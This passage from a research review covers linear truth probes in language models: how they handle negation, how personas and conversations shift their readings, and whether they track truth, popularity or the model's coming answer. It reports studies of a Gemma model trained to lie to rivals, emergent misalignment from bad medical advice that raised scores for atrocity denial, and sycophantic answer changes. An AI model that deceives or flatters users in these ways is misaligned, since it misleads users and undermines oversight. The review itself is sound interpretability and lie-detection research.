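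Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved as the theory predicts. It gave a correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting its activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones tended to raise the probability again.

Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible route, and their small model is much simpler than a real one. It had no access to the world, so an attribute was "true" only in the sense that it usually followed that subject in the training data. If the account is broadly right, a truth direction formed this way would track agreement with most of the training text. That matches the truth about the capital of France, but for the contested claim about pay and profits, a high score might only mean that more of the text supports it than opposes it. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning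 ones in every open dataset that Ceron and colleagues examined.

Tracking a writer's political side should also help a model predict text. If the model's representation of political side overlapped with its truth direction, a probe trained on plain facts would partly measure political side.

The truth direction doesn't seem to just measure how likely the wording is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that works on both must be using something other than probability.

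The truth probe also doesn't seem to pick out everything that somebody once believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of a past era believed from ones they didn't, and the two probes' directions were almost unrelated. But past beliefs that the modern world has rejected differ from opinions that most of the training text still supports.

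### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four conditions for belief, had earlier tested whether the first generation of probes still worked when statements were negated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes classified 81–83% of new scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

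These probes did worse than guessing, which would have scored about 50%, but better than a probe that ignored "not" completely. Such a probe would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong wherever it had previously been right. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy to only 53–60%. CCS did no better than chance, at 50–57%.

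The probes had evidently learned some other property that the true statements shared. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, includes social acceptability and popularity among the candidates. Researchers could rule out some of these by training on more varied statements, but only if they can label those statements as true or false. The post gives the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment as one example of a statement too debatable to label. So researchers often have to leave out the claims that would best separate truth from popularity.

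Later work has largely solved the problem with negation for simple facts. In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger and colleagues separated a general truth direction from a second direction that reverses when a statement is negated. Their classifier told simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's performance also depends on which layer it is trained on. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. In layers 4 to 10 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on those statements but scored close to 0 on negated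 ones. Probes trained on the middle layers did well on both.

In *Social Priors* (2026), a general truth direction in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 1.0 on both plain and negated statements. Across 15 models, the general truth direction scored at least 0.94 on new statements, with no sign that fine-tuning had made it worse. But when the threshold let through only 1% of false statements, the probe typically identified only half of the true ones. Even for plain facts, a probe can rank many statements very well and still be unreliable about a single one.

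Negation is therefore no longer a good reason to reject truth probes. The early probes' failure is still worrying, though, because they looked good until someone added "not" to the statements, and value claims differ from statements about cities in many more ways than that.

### When the probe finds Alice's opinion

CCS seemed to avoid the problem of labels, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that its two terms don't pick out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, *h*, which is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. It could be whether the question has an even number of words. Now imagine a probe with

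*p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*.

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore gets a perfect score even though its output contains no information about the answers. The proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a probe in practice, since the property also has to be easy to read from the activations. The team tested separately whether CCS finds such probes.

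They began with film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

The team then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copied, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the team had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

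In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general position, and the model had to work out what she would say about each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned her opinion instead of the right answer.

This is a serious problem for using CCS on political claims. The most prominent difference among contested claims may well be which party would agree with them. A probe that sorted claims by party would be consistent across negations and very confident, whatever the model itself accepted. Training on labelled facts makes this mistake less likely, because sorting by party doesn't help a probe classify claims about things like the location of Paris. But the probe could still learn a direction that mixes truth with approval, as the invented example mixed the first and second activations. The prompts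 about Alice also suggest that a probe's reading could depend on the character the model is writing as.

### Harder facts and easy ethics

Contested empirical claims also differ from simple facts in how much a model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the answer, but the simpler probes had learned the wrong direction for detecting it. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on sums with two or three steps.

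Starting the prompt with "Is the following correct?" also changed the truth directions for simple facts, making them almost perpendicular to the ones found without it. The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, and probes may be more reliable on larger ones. But it would be surprising if a probe that couldn't generalize from two cities to five worked well on claims about how a $15 minimum wage affects teenage employment.

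*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. It covers five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so a probe trained only on empirical facts could tell good conduct from bad.

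However, the ethical statements described behaviour rather than making value claims, as in "I told the jury the correct information". Nobody can say whether that is true, because there is no particular speaker or jury. Its label records that people generally approve of such behaviour. If a probe trained on facts gives it a high score, the probe is responding to something broader than truth, perhaps a general sense of being correct or acceptable. Ying and colleagues also used behaviour "generally recognized" as ethical, so the result doesn't show what the probe would do when informed people disagree.

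The same probes failed to detect when a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user, which is where a tester would most need them. Ying and colleagues asked a model science questions, then asked again after a user who claimed relevant expertise had suggested an answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Probes trained on all the types of data together did well, so a general direction does exist, but researchers can't find it from facts alone.

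Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on the non-ethical statements scored 0.74 at detecting these changed answers in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the post-trained version. A probe trained on facts could therefore miss a political verdict that a model gives to please the user.

Ying and colleagues also steered the model by pushing its activations along different directions. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction would be the most useful for comparing facts with values, but the model may hardly use it.

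### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes label every statement true or false, even when neither label fits. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third label, "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge doesn't support the statement or its negation strongly enough to pass a threshold. They made examples by inventing names that no model could have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

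Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Probes built only to separate true from false often confidently assigned one of those labels to invented statements, even with a procedure that let them abstain. The researchers then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined them, which worked much better and transferred better to new subjects.

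The directions for "true" and "false" were also nearly independent. A measure of how many dimensions they occupied came to 1.93, where 1 means they lie on a single line, as exact opposites would, and 2 means they are fully independent. A low score for truth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats a statement as false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as another kind of statement that two-category probes can't represent, though they didn't test any. A "neither" probe trained to detect ignorance could easily miss disagreement, and miss value claims altogether. A model's training data contains nothing about the invented city of Staakess, but it probably contains thousands of arguments for and against the minimum wage.

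How researchers label doubtful statements can also change a probe's results on ordinary ones. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the three-way probe on the same 16 models. The retrained probe no longer accepted 2.1% of all true statements about cities, 4.5% of those about medicines and 32.7% of those about word meanings. For word meanings, this was 47% of the true statements the probe had accepted before.

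Relabelling statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, caused far fewer changes, at 0.4%, 0.6% and 4.1%. When the models were asked directly, their answers also changed more after they were given invented statements as background beliefs than after they were given fictional ones.

The probing results show that the boundary between true and not true can depend heavily on how researchers treat unclear cases. Only the probe changed, so the results aren't evidence of a change in the models. The boundary was least stable for word meanings, which are looser than the locations of cities and closer to the question of whether a wage bill is a "burden". Dies and colleagues leave disputed claims for future work. A researcher who trained a probe on value claims would have to decide how to label each one.

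### Matched harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS directly to value-laden statements. They wrote pairs of one harmful and one safe statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In a second set, the two statements differed only by the word "not". Each set had a little over 600 pairs, and they tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

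Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, adds "Yes" and "No" to both statements and gets four scores from the probe. If *s* stands for the safe statement and *h* for the harmful one, the scores are *p*(*s*⁺), *p*(*s*⁻), *p*(*h*⁺) and *p*(*h*⁻). A consistent model should treat agreeing with the safe statement like disagreeing with the harmful one. Polar Consistency measures how far it departs from this:

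PC = ½ [ (*p*(*s*⁺) − *p*(*h*⁻))² + (*p*(*s*⁻) − *p*(*h*⁺))² ] × sign(Δ₁) × sign(Δ₂),

where Δ₁ = *p*(*s*⁺) − *p*(*h*⁺) and Δ₂ = *p*(*h*⁻) − *p*(*s*⁻). Despite the name, values near zero are best. A negative value means that the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different sides. The Contradiction Index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = *p*(*s*⁺) × *p*(*h*⁺) + *p*(*s*⁻) × *p*(*h*⁻).

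In one of the paper's examples, the safe statement gets 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and the harmful one gets 0.11 and 0.89. PC is then about 0.001 and CI is 0.17, both good results. But a model that favoured the harmful statement would do almost as well. With scores of 0.14 and 0.86 for the safe statement and 0.91 and 0.09 for the harmful one, PC is 0.003 and CI is 0.20. PC and CI measure how coherent the readings are. To find out which statement the model favours, a tester also needs the probe's accuracy in separating safe statements from harmful ones, which again depends on human labels.

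This accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. Models trained to follow instructions, or for tasks such as detecting hate speech, generally had higher accuracy and less contradiction.

To check that the probe was using the meaning of "not", the team replaced the word with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by an average of 0.27 and CI by 0.32. Switching between the two kinds of pair changed PC by only 0.03 and CI by 0.07. Since "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, the probe couldn't have succeeded just by detecting the word. This is good evidence that the readings depended on how the negation changed the sentence's meaning.

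The readings were less clear-cut than the worked example, though. In the larger models, the median CI associated with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41. A probe that returned 0.5 for every claim would have a CI of 0.5, so a CI of 0.41 still reflects a lot of contradiction.

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the results as signs of a model's latent beliefs about harm, but the design can't rule out simpler explanations. The safe statements are also more accurate, more polite and more acceptable to say in public, and Farquhar and colleagues' proof implies that CCS could have detected any of these differences instead. The simpler explanations would be weaker for claims about pay and profits, because respectable people defend both sides, but the tester would also lose the labels used to calculate accuracy.

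### What a high score would need behind it

Suppose a probe that is 95% accurate on facts gives the claim about pay and profits a score of 0.95. Neither number is the probability that the model accepts the claim. The accuracy was measured on a different kind of sentence, and the score is often just a distance from a boundary, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate statements of that kind. High scores have a similar problem, because the formulas produce a number for any activations, including those from a meaningless sentence such as "Wages are more glorpish than profits."

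A tester could begin by checking whether nonsense of this sort also scores highly. If it does, the score for the real claim means very little. The negations of the claim and of its reworded versions should get low scores. Probes fitted by different methods and on different facts should give similar results, unlike the two in the invented example.

The most useful check would test the probe on claims about the same subject whose truth is settled, including unpopular truths and popular falsehoods that favour each side. If the probe scored the popular falsehoods highly, it would be measuring agreement with the text. A probe that separated the truths from the falsehoods would deserve more trust on factual claims about wages, but it could still respond to popularity on questions with no factual answer.

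Even if a probe passed every check, it might be detecting that the model accepts the claim about pay, which is all that calling the claim true means on the deflationary view. Or it might be detecting that most people who write about pay agree with the claim. The scores would differ between these two cases only where the model's position differs from the popular one, and a tester would need evidence from outside the probe to know where that happens.

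## Does the internal reading change when the model takes on a point of view?

To test whether a high truth score reflects more than popular opinion, researchers can keep the claim and the probe the same and change the character the model is writing as. The claim "Raising the pay of the worst-paid matters more than protecting profits" is equally popular in the training text whether the model answers as a union organiser or a hedge-fund manager. If the score changes with the character, the probe isn't only measuring popularity, but it may be measuring the character's opinion instead of the model's.

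Researchers have tested this with political, historical and conversational personas. Their results look contradictory, and some of the disagreement probably comes from how they measured the internal reading.

### One probe, two political personas

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained probes on uncontroversial material and then applied them to political claims. For truth, they used 9,192 paired statements based on Wikipedia articles. In one pair, one statement calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film and the other calls it a romantic comedy. For morality, they used 8,000 first-person actions, such as telling a supervisor the truth about being sick or lying about it. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, had no persona while the probes were trained. The team recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it would reply.

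They built three kinds of probe. One applied logistic regression to all 4,096 activations. Another used eight components found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. The third used the model's representations of words such as "accurate" and "mistaken", which made it less likely to pick up accidental differences between the true and false sentences.

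The team then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to 360 contested truth claims and 300 contested actions. The claims covered 12 topics, including climate change and election integrity, and the actions covered 30, including abortion and gun ownership. GPT-5-mini had written half of each set as things liberals would endorse and half as things conservatives would.

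With no persona, the probes rated most of the liberal stances true or acceptable. This matched the model's answers, which tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. The logistic regression probe gave liberal truth claims a median score of 86%, which rose to 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three probes.

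The moral judgements changed even more. The median score for conservative moral stances was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative persona, depending on the probe.

The personas had much less effect on the probes' readings of ordinary facts. The truth probes were 94–99% accurate on these facts with no persona and stayed accurate under both personas, although the sparse-autoencoder probe dropped from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. Many conservative truth claims still scored as false under the conservative persona, and the model's answers followed the same pattern. For example, it rarely denied that climate change is real, even when answering as a Republican.

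Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the work on seven more models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the personas was close to zero in the early layers and appeared about 40–50% of the way through. The only significant result in the wrong direction came from one probe on the smallest model.

The truth claims are less contested than the label suggests. One of them, that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, is false, so some of the default lean towards liberal claims may reflect accuracy. The moral stances have no agreed correct answers, so they are better evidence about value judgements. GPT-5-mini's guesses about who would endorse each statement are also no substitute for a survey, though bad guesses would tend to shrink the gap between the personas rather than create one.

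The probes' accuracy on ordinary facts is weak evidence that they measure truth rather than what the current character would say. Democrats and Republicans agree that *2001* is science fiction, so a probe that measured what the character would say could be just as accurate. A test that distinguishes the two needs characters who get plain facts wrong.

### Personas who were wrong about the facts

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used fifteen personas from the past, including Charles Darwin, Machiavelli and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had a model write 120 falsehoods the persona would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin's believed set, for example, includes the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Since all the statements are false today, the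 two sets differ only in whether the persona would endorse them. The model's instructions excluded anything still open to debate.

The team trained truth probes on plain modern facts. They placed each statement in the user's turn and recorded activations at the end of the statement. They then rescaled the probes' scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona every time when the prompt described it, and 98% of the time after light fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. But the fine-tuning raised the truth scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

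Prompting had a more complicated effect. On the probe's original scale, a persona prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement. Scores fell by 1.61 for claims true in both periods and by 1.88 for falsehoods the persona rejected, but by only 0.91 for falsehoods it believed. Because chat formatting shifts all the scores, the team relied on the difference between the two kinds of falsehood. That difference favoured the persona's beliefs for all fifteen personas.

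They describe role-play as shallow, which fits the absolute scores better than the relative ones. The persona's beliefs moved 0.7 closer to the true claims, and in a related analysis the two groups started about 1.5 apart. So even in this study, a prompt moved the reading partway towards the character's opinions, but it didn't make false beliefs look true.

### Training that changes more than the voice

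Sturgeon and colleagues also tried Open Character Training, a more thorough method that starts from a short description of a character's voice and worldview. Developers train the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its out-of-character answers, then train it on self-descriptions written in character. The training raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by 0.12 on Llama and 0.09 on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. On Llama, it also clearly lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's contemporaries rejected, which neither prompting nor light fine-tuning did.

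The largest change came from emergent misalignment. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes this as narrow training, for example on insecure code, that makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, and 6% of its answers to unrelated open questions were then misaligned. Statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by an average of 0.28 on the truth scale, while false statements about ordinary facts rose by only 0.01.

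Purely moral statements moved less on Llama. Endorsements of violence, such as the claim that torture is a legitimate way to get intelligence, rose by 0.03, and endorsements of crime rose by 0.07. In these categories, "true" only means the accepted moral view. The same two categories rose by 0.16 and 0.21 on Qwen 2.5 14B, so Llama's results don't support a general rule that this training moves factual claims more than moral ones.

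More training generally had a larger effect. The rise on Llama was 0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad medical advice and 0.28 after 7,049. Training on three harmful datasets together produced a rise of 0.51, but part of that was because all the scores rose, including those for harmless facts.

Emergent misalignment also changed the truth direction itself. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.58 between the original Llama's truth direction and the misaligned model's, compared with 0.97 after light persona fine-tuning. The team had therefore trained a new probe for each model, which might have created the rise for atrocity denial. But the rise was larger when they applied the original probe to the misaligned model, at 0.48 instead of 0.29.

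They also ran two behavioural tests. In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
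| Light persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lightly fine-tuned model often withdrew the claim while staying in character. Pressure alone doesn't explain this, because the model stood by true statements from the persona's era 65% of the time.

The misaligned models' behaviour is harder to interpret. They also stuck to false claims about harmless subjects, so they may simply have become more likely to stick to any claim. That can't be the whole explanation, because the misaligned Llama stuck to misaligned falsehoods more often (56%) than to ordinary truths (35%).

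Truth scores were only a rough guide to which claims a model would defend. The lightly fine-tuned models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims that scored one above. In the misaligned model, there was no such relationship between a claim's score and whether the model defended it. Open Character Training also produced the most resistance to challenge, with less than half the rise in truth scores.

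### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Some prompts have much larger effects than a description of Darwin. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with the answers already filled in, and recorded its activations over the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the probe's raw score, *a*⁺ the right answer to question *q* and *a*⁻ the wrong one, their measure is

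margin = Σ [ φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻) ],

summed over the questions. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher than right ones overall.

The team first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative for both a factuality probe and an ethics probe. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, so the probes could have been measuring which answer the situation called for. The team therefore retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples so that it would keep tracking the facts when the model had to say the reverse.

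The retrained probe's scores still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Scores reversed only for questions on the conversation's topic and stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but was still 95% on general facts.

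The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the team treated it as a fact that the model has no conscious experience, and philosophers disagree about that.

The researchers pasted in these conversations as though Gemma had written them, and they got similar results when Gemma wrote its own side of the one about consciousness. In a scripted argument between two models over whether they were conscious, the reading swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious.

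Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and hadn't changed its beliefs. Their view is reasonable, since something that reversed at every turn would hardly count as a belief. The results provide less evidence about values, because the team used the ethics probe only in the "opposite day" test, when the model had explicit instructions to reverse its answers.

A reading can also change without a persona. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put premises before a conclusion, such as "Four children are playing in some water" before "The children are wet". For Llama 2 7B, one of their probes, trained on science conclusions without premises, gave conclusions an average score of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after premises that supported them, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them.

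A reading of belief should behave this way, but unrelated premises, and even strings of random characters, changed the score by about as much as the real premises did. Training the probe with premises present roughly halved this error. Because adding any text before a claim can change its score, tests of personas need a control. The two political prompts work fairly well as controls for each other, since they are almost the same length and had opposite effects.

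Schouten and colleagues also found signs that a model trained to follow instructions was more likely than its base model to treat a premise as true because the prompt asserted it. If a user tells an assistant that a higher minimum wage ruined their town, the scores for later claims about wages might change because the model treats the story as true, even if its values stay the same.

When the team pushed the activations for a supporting premise towards falsehood in Llama 2 13B, the conclusion's score fell by about ten percentage points. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction in its reasoning rather than just producing it as a by-product. Such use is one of the conditions Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief.

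### Are contested claims different from settled ones?

The political and historical results might differ because they involve different kinds of claims. A model could use the same settled facts for all its characters while its answers to disputed questions vary by character. Consistent with this, the scores for ordinary facts mostly stayed the same under the political personas and in Gemma's conversations, and the Republican persona seldom denied climate change.

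But scores can also reverse on questions with clear answers, as they did for the chakra questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from three models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. It tested eight existing probes, and many failed to mark the characters' false answers as false. Failures were especially common when the true answers appeared under the same persona prompt as the false ones. The shape of the earth is a settled fact, so whether the character disputes a claim seems to matter more than whether society does.

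Some of the disagreement could also come from the units. Kozlowski and colleagues report probabilities, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues measure how far a statement has moved from the average false statement towards the average true one. As a made-up example, suppose that ordinary true statements have an average raw score of 6 and false ones −6, and that a change of persona moves a contested claim from 0.5 to −0.5. The probability falls from 62% to 38%, which looks like a reversal, but on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale the claim has moved by only 0.08, or 1/12 of the distance between the two averages.

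The political effects are probably too large for this to explain them fully. Even the smallest change consistent with the moral results, from 21% to 67%, is a raw change of about 2. With the same invented averages, that is 0.17, more than three times the effect of light fine-tuning on a historical persona. A better comparison would test both kinds of claim with both kinds of persona, on the same model and scale.

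If the difference between contested and settled claims is the main cause, a probe's score for the claim about pay and profits mostly measures the character's values. The model's characters would all share some facts, but the model might have no single position on pay for the probe to find.

### Where researchers take the reading

Sturgeon and colleagues took their readings at the end of a statement, and Kozlowski and colleagues took theirs just before the reply. By that point the model has to be preparing a reply, which the persona affects. In a separate measurement of how the model represents words, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the difference between the political personas was about half as large when averaged over the prompt's tokens (excluding the persona instruction) as at the last token.

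Asking for a judgement also makes a difference, as Poulis and colleagues found when they added the question "Is the following correct?" The prompts with and without the question ended in different punctuation, so the team replaced the final colon with a full stop and got much the same results in the layers that mattered. Other ways of asking produced directions close to each other. So the request to judge seems to change the direction more than the particular token or wording does. Sturgeon and colleagues' statements about aether included no such request.

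Position doesn't explain everything, though. The historical results hardly changed when the researchers moved the statements from the user's turn to the model's. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after the answer had appeared in the text and still found reversals.

A tester who wants to know how the network represents a claim, regardless of which character is speaking, should probably read the activations at the claim's last word, before any question. Activations just before the reply are more likely to reflect the values of the character about to speak. Neither position is guaranteed to give the intended reading. A persona prompt comes before the claim, so it can already have affected the activations at the claim's last word.

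### Truth, or the answer about to come?

A simpler possibility is that some truth probes measure what the model is about to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a game in which a model is given a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are the same in every example, so they can't tell from the training data which one the probe has learned.

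Jayabahu calls this complete overlap perfect aliasing. When the probe is then applied to conversations with rivals, the two possibilities make opposite predictions. The probe's ranking score, AUROC, has to satisfy

AUROC(expected answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth),

because the expected answer is always the reverse of the truth. Gemma 2 9B, after training that rewarded it for deceiving rivals, lied to them every time. In its final layer, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 as a detector of truth, and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the expected answer.

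A reversed reading like this one doesn't show that a model has lost track of the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have found a copy of the secret value, which the prompt stated, but the activations did contain the true value.

The political probes had the same problem. Kozlowski and colleagues trained them on uncontroversial statements with no persona, where the true answer is nearly always the answer the model would give. The probes could therefore have learned to predict the model's answer instead of detecting truth. Such probes would be accurate on ordinary facts under both personas, but their scores on political claims would change with the persona. They would also reproduce the exceptions, such as the Republican persona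 that doesn't deny climate change. I think this explains the political truth scores better than a change in what the model believes, although nobody has tested it directly on those claims.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a truth probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with models' own confidence on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On Marks and Tegmark's plain facts, logistic regression probes did better than the model's confidence in all fifteen models, and difference-of-means probes did better in eleven. So the probes captured some information that the models' answers didn't. However, those tests didn't involve personas, and a probe could add information on plain facts and still change with the persona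 on political claims.

Lampinen and colleagues' retrained probe is also hard to explain this way. Its training included opposite-day examples, in which the true answer differed from the expected one, yet its scores still reversed in the chakra conversation. The probe could have learned to disregard an obvious game but not a character who sincerely believes in chakras. It would then measure what the character believes, which may differ from what the character says.

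The lie-detector study includes a test that separates a character's beliefs from its answers. Its prompts describe characters with a private false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, and add that the character may or may not state it. In a second test, the false answers are more likely than the true ones. In a third, the false answers follow a formatting instruction that the true ones break. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests.

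The same researchers, von Klinski and colleagues, then trained a simple probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with the instructions. This probe passed all three tests and was the best at separating facts from falsehoods during role-play. So researchers can build a probe that mostly tracks the facts whichever role the model plays, at least for facts they can label.

A tester could apply such a probe to the political claims. If its scores no longer changed with the persona, the earlier probes were probably measuring the answer the model was about to give. If they still changed, the persona would be affecting something deeper than the reply. The tester should train the probe once and keep it fixed. On one set of trials, Jayabahu found that a probe retrained for a new prompt scored 0.080, while one trained earlier on a reference prompt scored 0.986. Both had been perfect on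 conversations with allies. Kozlowski and colleagues kept their probes fixed, so retraining can't have caused their results.

### Whose values would the probe be measuring?

With no persona in the prompt, the model still answers as the Assistant, so the 86% for liberal truth claims at best measures the Assistant's views. Under the Republican persona, the same network produced nearly the opposite pattern, and neither result obviously reflects the network's own views.

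Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what the helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, so they count a persona's contrary statement as a lie even if it fits the character. This makes sense for safety, because a user who is told that the moon landing was staged gets the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for saying it. The definition works less well for claims about pay and profits, because a developer may have trained the Assistant to give both sides consistently, which would leave no default belief for a probe to recover.

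The possible explanations also have different consequences for anyone measuring values:

- If the probe measures the coming answer, it adds little to simply asking the model, and all the doubts about spoken verdicts apply to it as well.
- If it measures what the current character believes, it can reveal more than the answer does, for instance when the character is being tactful. But the values belong to the character, and a new prompt can replace them.
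- If a score stays the same under characters who would disagree about the claim, it is better evidence of something that belongs to the network. That could be a value, but a popular opinion in the training text would also stay the same.

For moral questions, the political results fit the second possibility better than the third, and they may also fit the first. A single sentence in the prompt changed the median verdict on conservative moral stances from unacceptable to acceptable. The network seems able to represent both sides' judgements and to apply whichever set the prompt selects. The changes also resembled the differences between word representations that the team had trained separately on liberal and conservative writing, so the personas may largely reproduce partisan text.

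Unlike role-play, emergent misalignment needs no persona prompt. The training changed how the model scored atrocity denial when it was answering as itself, or at least as its default character. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already has, whereas this training partly reshapes the model's worldview. The training could instead have made a nastier character the default, which would fit Marks and colleagues' account of personas.

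Researchers could test this by asking the misaligned model to play an honest historian. If the scores for atrocity denial returned to normal, the change would probably be in the model's default character. If they stayed high even when the historian's answers were accurate, it would be more plausible that the network itself had changed.

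## Do models represent moral and political values separately from truth?

A truth probe can pick up what the current character would say or believe, so it can measure values indirectly. Researchers have also looked for values directly, by searching activations for directions that correspond to moral concerns such as loyalty, or to political positions such as support for free markets. They found such directions in every model they examined. It is much harder to establish whether any of these models favours one end of a direction over the other.

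### Directions for moral concerns

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. Conservatives tend to give the binding concerns more weight than liberals do.

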